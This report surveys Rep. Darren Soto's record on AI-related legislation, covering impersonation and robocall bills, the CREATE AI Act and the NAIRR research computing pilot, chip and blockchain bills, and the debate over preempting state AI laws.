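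The SHIELD Act came out of an investigation by the Orlando station WKMG into an imposter who had linked racial slurs to a University of Central Florida student. The station took its investigation to Soto in November 2023, according to its report *Proposed SHIELD Act for identity theft victims hits Congress* (2024). Soto raised the issue at a subcommittee hearing in April 2024 and introduced the bill in May.

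The *SHIELD Act* (2024) would let people sue anyone who uses their identity without permission to post "libelous, slanderous, or criminal" material online as if it came from them. A successful plaintiff could recover actual damages and legal fees, and the court could order the website to publish a notice that someone else was the source. The bill would apply to impersonation by any method, including a cloned voice or a stolen name and photo. It might not fit well with the case that inspired it, in which someone falsely attributed racial slurs to a student. Slurs are not usually libelous or criminal in themselves, so the student would have to persuade a court that the false attribution was libel.

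The SHIELD Act is also far tougher on technology companies than the AI Fraud Accountability Act. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The bill would remove that protection for imposters' posts. Soto argued in *Soto Introduces SHIELD Act to Protect Victims of Online Identity Theft* (Office of Rep. Darren Soto, 2024) that the internet had changed greatly in nearly 30 years and that victims needed "somewhere to go to defend their reputation". He had a point, because imposters are often anonymous and the website may be the only party a victim can find.

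However, the text doesn't require that the website knew about the post or had a chance to take it down. A social network could be liable as soon as an imposter posted something. Courts might well reject that, since the First Amendment generally requires some degree of fault before anyone owes damages for defamation. If they accepted it, cautious websites would have good reason to delete anything a user disowned, including posts the user actually wrote and later regretted. LegiScan's *Comments* lists no cosponsors for the bill.

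The much more modest *Roboblock Act* (2024) would give the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, 180 days to make them offer customers a free service that blocks robocalls "highly likely to be illegal". The bill never uses the words "artificial intelligence", but it would cover AI voices because its definition of a robocall includes any call or text that uses "an artificial or prerecorded voice or an artificially generated message", even if a person dialed the number by hand. Ten days after Soto introduced the bill, the FCC ruled that existing limits on "artificial" voices in phone calls also apply to AI-generated ones.

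Free blocking would probably help most against mass calling, where thousands of similar calls make a pattern that a phone company can spot. It would do less for the grandmother in the earlier example, because a single call from an ordinary-looking number gives the company little evidence of a scam.

Soto introduced the Roboblock Act on the same day that Frank Pallone introduced the Do Not Disturb Act, a large robocall package with Soto as one of its four original cosponsors. Section 108 of the package, in AGORA's *Do Not Disturb Act* (2024), contains the same blocking requirement as the Roboblock Act, so Soto's bill was one piece of a wider Democratic plan. LegiList's *Roboblock Act* and LegiScan's *US HB7116* show no progress on either bill after the first week.

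Two other sections of Pallone's package closely resemble the QUIET Act, which Eric Sorensen, an Illinois Democrat, introduced in February 2025. The bill would require anyone using AI to imitate a human in a robocall or automated text to say so at the start, according to CongressDocket's *QUIET Act*. Because scammers will not comply, this rule would mostly affect legitimate businesses with AI callers. To target fraud, the bill would also double the maximum fines for illegal robocalls that use AI to impersonate someone in order to defraud or harm, according to PolicySoup's *QUIET Act*.

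The QUIET Act is broader than the AI Fraud Accountability Act in some ways. It covers text messages, fake companies and harm other than financial loss, and it doesn't require the fake to be indistinguishable from the real thing. But it applies only to robocalls, so it wouldn't cover a fake broker on a video site.

Soto has a small part in the QUIET Act. LegiPlex's *US Representative Darren Soto* lists it separately from the bills he cosponsored on the day they were introduced. LegiPlex's *Us Congress House Bill HB1027* lists two Republicans, Brian Fitzpatrick and Juan Ciscomani, among the other cosponsors. In July 2026 an Energy and Commerce subcommittee included the bill in a hearing on illegal robocalls, which the Office of Rep. Eric Sorensen's *Sorensen’s Bipartisan Bill to Fight Robocall Scams Clears Key Step* (2026) presented as a milestone. The subcommittee had not yet voted on the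 bill.

Other members sponsored the best-known deepfake bills (the TAKE IT DOWN, DEFIANCE, NO FAKES and DEEPFAKES Accountability Acts), though Soto may have cosponsored some of them. As of August 2026, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law. In January 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of fake sexual images sue. In June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act, which covers AI copies of people's voices and likenesses (Manfredi, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*).

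## The CREATE AI Act and other AI bills by colleagues

Soto has cosponsored thousands of bills but not the CREATE AI Act, which would give university researchers shared access to the expensive computing that AI research needs. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced it in 2023 as H.R. 5077. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 2385, in 2025.

BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* lists Eshoo and 68 cosponsors, and Soto is not among them. The list looks complete, because the American Institute of Physics's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the same total. For the 2025 version, PRIA's *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, a page on a legislative tracker, lists 36 cosponsors through October 5, 2026, again without Soto. He is also missing from the slightly older list in LegiScan's *US HB2385*. He could have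 joined after October 5, but that would be very late.

His absence probably doesn't mean that he opposes the bill. The New Democrat Coalition, to which he belongs, endorsed the 2023 version on the same list as his own Jobs of the Future Act. That was the group's decision, though, and Soto does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill.

Soto did not cosponsor the CREATE AI Act, though he had plenty of chances. Four of the six cosponsors of his Jobs of the Future Act signed on (Blunt Rochester, Fitzpatrick, Molinaro and Nunn), as did Doris Matsui and Lori Trahan, his partners on blockchain and product safety. Since Soto cosponsors bills so freely, the most likely explanation is that research computing is not a priority for him or that nobody asked him to cosponsor the bill.

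### What researchers would get

Training a large AI model can take thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, which most universities cannot afford but the biggest technology companies can. Suppose a professor at the University of Central Florida wants to know why a medical AI system makes mistakes with older patients. She might need to retrain it dozens of times on different data, and a few of those runs could use up her lab's budget. If she gives up, only the people selling the system may be able to answer the question.

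The bill's answer is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF has run as a pilot since January 2024. The bill would establish it in law. According to PRIA's summary of the 2025 version, NAIRR would offer:

- computing time, both on dedicated machines and through cloud services
- curated datasets
- open-source software and interfaces for connecting to other tools
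- teaching materials
- testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems

Obernolte said the tools for developing AI are "out of reach for most Americans" (MeriTalk, 2025), but most Americans would not qualify for NAIRR either. It would be open to US-based researchers, teachers and students affiliated with a college, nonprofit, federal agency or federally funded research center. Small businesses could use it if they had received funding from a federal agency, such as a small business research grant. A self-employed programmer would not qualify unless the NSF and the White House science office added a new category. The bill would exclude people who work for certain foreign governments.

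Even with those limits, the bill would help many people who now have little access. Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation* argues that better access would help researchers and students develop safe and trustworthy AI. This is plausible, since outside researchers need to run their own experiments to check companies' claims.

### Who would run it and pay for it

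A steering subcommittee under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would oversee NAIRR. In the 2023 version, the director of that office would have chaired the equivalent committee, according to Tech Policy Press' *CREATE AI Act of 2023*. A program management office at the NSF would write the rules and hold a competition to choose an organization outside government that would run daily operations. The NSF office would review that organization's work at least once a year and could replace it for poor performance.

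The professor would apply for computing time under rules covering privacy, ethics and safety. She would also have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards, with stricter ones for riskier users. If she were approved, she could use a free tier and perhaps pay for more at prices based on cost. The NSF office would have to reserve a "significant share" of computing time for research on privacy and ethics, and give that research priority when demand was high. "Significant share" is vague, but the provision could help researchers whose work has little commercial value.

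The bill would give the NSF a year to set up NAIRR, but only if Congress provided funds in a separate spending bill. CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) notes that the 2025 version names no funding level. The 2023 version had no direct appropriation either, according to American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker*.

The main change in 2025 was a new section letting NAIRR accept donations. Companies could give money, cloud computing, data or AI models, and federal agencies could also contribute. The sponsors said this would avoid "a massive new federal expenditure". MeriTalk described NAIRR as running on donations instead of new federal funding, but according to PRIA's summary, donations would supplement appropriations, which would still have to pay for the free tier.

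### Doubts about cost, scale and donors

If Congress passed the CREATE AI Act but provided no money, the NSF would have to fund NAIRR from its existing budget. A professor might then get computing time but lose the grant that pays her research assistant. The Computing Research Association, which represents many of the people who would use NAIRR, thought donations were unlikely to make up for the missing federal money and even asked whether researchers should want the program on those terms.

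NAIRR would also be too small to let universities build rivals to the strongest commercial models. The task force that designed it estimated in 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and the largest AI companies each spend far more than that on computing in a single year. But most academic work doesn't require building such models. Researchers can learn a lot by training small models, adapting existing ones or testing them for errors, and a modest amount of computing time could make such a study possible.

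Donations may be the harder problem. A cloud company can donate credits that work only on its own platform, and students who learn on it may later become paying customers. It would be worse if the professor found a serious flaw in a donor's model and the company gave nothing the next year. Federal oversight and an independent operator would offer some protection, but neither could make a company keep giving.

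The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google and IBM among the bill's supporters. They backed the version without the donations section, and they would benefit from a larger supply of trained researchers, so their support doesn't show that they wanted influence over NAIRR. Still, a program that depended heavily on such companies would be badly placed to examine their products. Reliable public funding would reduce that risk, but the bill doesn't guarantee it.

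### The bill stalls while the pilot grows

| Version | Introduced | Lead sponsor | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, H.R. 5077 | July 28, 2023 | Eshoo | Ordered reported by voice vote, September 11, 2024 |
| Senate companion | July 27, 2023 | Heinrich | Approved by committee, July 31, 2024 |
| House, H.R. 2385 | March 26, 2025 | Obernolte | Ordered reported 29–0, June 25, 2026 |
| Senate, S. 4441 | April 29, 2026 | Heinrich and Todd Young | Introduced |

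Committees in both chambers approved the first version in 2024, but neither chamber passed it before that Congress ended. The House Science Committee approved the second version with no votes against. According to the committee's record of the meeting, members made technical changes and adopted an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to ensure that NAIRR's resources work together.

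In the Senate, Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Young, an Indiana Republican, reintroduced the bill with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026) stresses workforce AI skills as well as research.

A lack of floor time seems to be holding up the bill. CRA predicted in 2025 that it would pass only as part of a larger package, and so far that looks right. As of October 2026, the House had held no recorded vote on H.R. 2385, which will lapse in January if Congress does not act.

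The NSF has proceeded without the CREATE AI Act. The pilot began under an executive order from President Biden and continued after President Trump revoked that order. The NSF now plans to turn the successful parts of the pilot into a lasting national resource. In September the agency awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

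The new center will build a single online portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organizations that supply computing and data. The NSF says these include more than 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. That is a respectable start, but a small number for a country with thousands of colleges.

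The $35 million works out at $7 million a year, and none of it will buy computers. The NSF's call for proposals limited the award to operations, management and coordination, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Other federal programs, universities and companies have to provide the computing. The NSF is launching a separate $100 million program for regional AI infrastructure, starting with ten hubs, Bennet (2026) reported in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*.

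All this makes the CREATE AI Act less urgent than it was in 2023, because researchers can already use a version of what it would create. The bill would still make NAIRR harder to close. An agency can end a program it started on its own authority, but ending one that Congress has required takes another law, or at least Congress's refusal to fund it. The bill would also make the reserved time for privacy and ethics research a legal requirement.

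### Semiconductors and blockchain

LegiPlex's *Authored & Sponsored Legislation* also lists Soto as a cosponsor of the Semiconductor Technology Advancement and Research Act, or STAR Act (H.R. 802), a bill on tax credits for the chip industry. The bill dates from January 28, 2025, and shows no progress after its introduction. It could affect AI companies indirectly because they need huge numbers of advanced chips, but the same credits would help makers of chips for cars or phones.

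Local chip manufacturing at NeoCity probably matters more to Soto. His support for the STAR Act fits that interest well and is weak evidence of any view on AI.

He has been more active on blockchain. In early 2025 he was an original cosponsor of the Deploying American Blockchains Act, which passed the House that June, and of the Securities Clarity Act, which deals with how securities law treats digital tokens. The same interest had drawn him to the Consumer Safety Technology Act.

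### Regulating AI developers

Soto has no known bill or cosponsorship on algorithmic accountability (making companies assess the automated systems they use for decisions about people), chatbots and children, safety testing of advanced models, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. He cosponsors many bills, so he may have signed on to something on these subjects that drew little attention, particularly before 2025. But he has not led a bill on any of them, and he does not seem to have made a notable statement about them in committee.

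Colleagues have given him a growing number of bills to support. At the June 2026 meeting that approved the CREATE AI Act, the House Science Committee also approved:

- the AI Security and Innovation Act, with an amendment telling a federal AI center to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own
- the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would create a voluntary program for reporting failures and security weaknesses
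- the READ AI Models Act, which would produce voluntary templates for documenting how developers build and test their models

Soto does not sit on that committee, so he could not vote on these bills there. Like his own approach to product safety, the flaw-reporting bill would help officials spot problems sooner without placing new duties on companies.

A tougher proposal followed in July. It would introduce audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Soto has no known role in that bill either.

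In May 2025, Republicans on Soto's committee, Energy and Commerce, advanced a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a huge budget bill. Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* that an amendment to remove the ban failed. Supporters said the ban would prevent a confusing patchwork of state rules and give Congress time to write national rules. Opponents said it would leave consumers, especially children, unprotected.

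Both sides repeated those arguments a week later at a hearing of the Commerce, Manufacturing and Trade Subcommittee, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing*. Soto sits on the subcommittee but does not appear to have played a prominent part in the dispute.

He voted against the budget bill on the House floor that month, as did every other Democrat. The bill also cut Medicaid and extended tax cuts, so his vote is almost no evidence of his view of state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

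The idea returned in a milder form in June 2026. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years and write some existing federal AI programs into law. A Democrat could support this more easily than the 2025 ban because it would be shorter and come with some federal rules. Soto's position on it is not known. In September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon, so he may not have to take a position until the next Congress.
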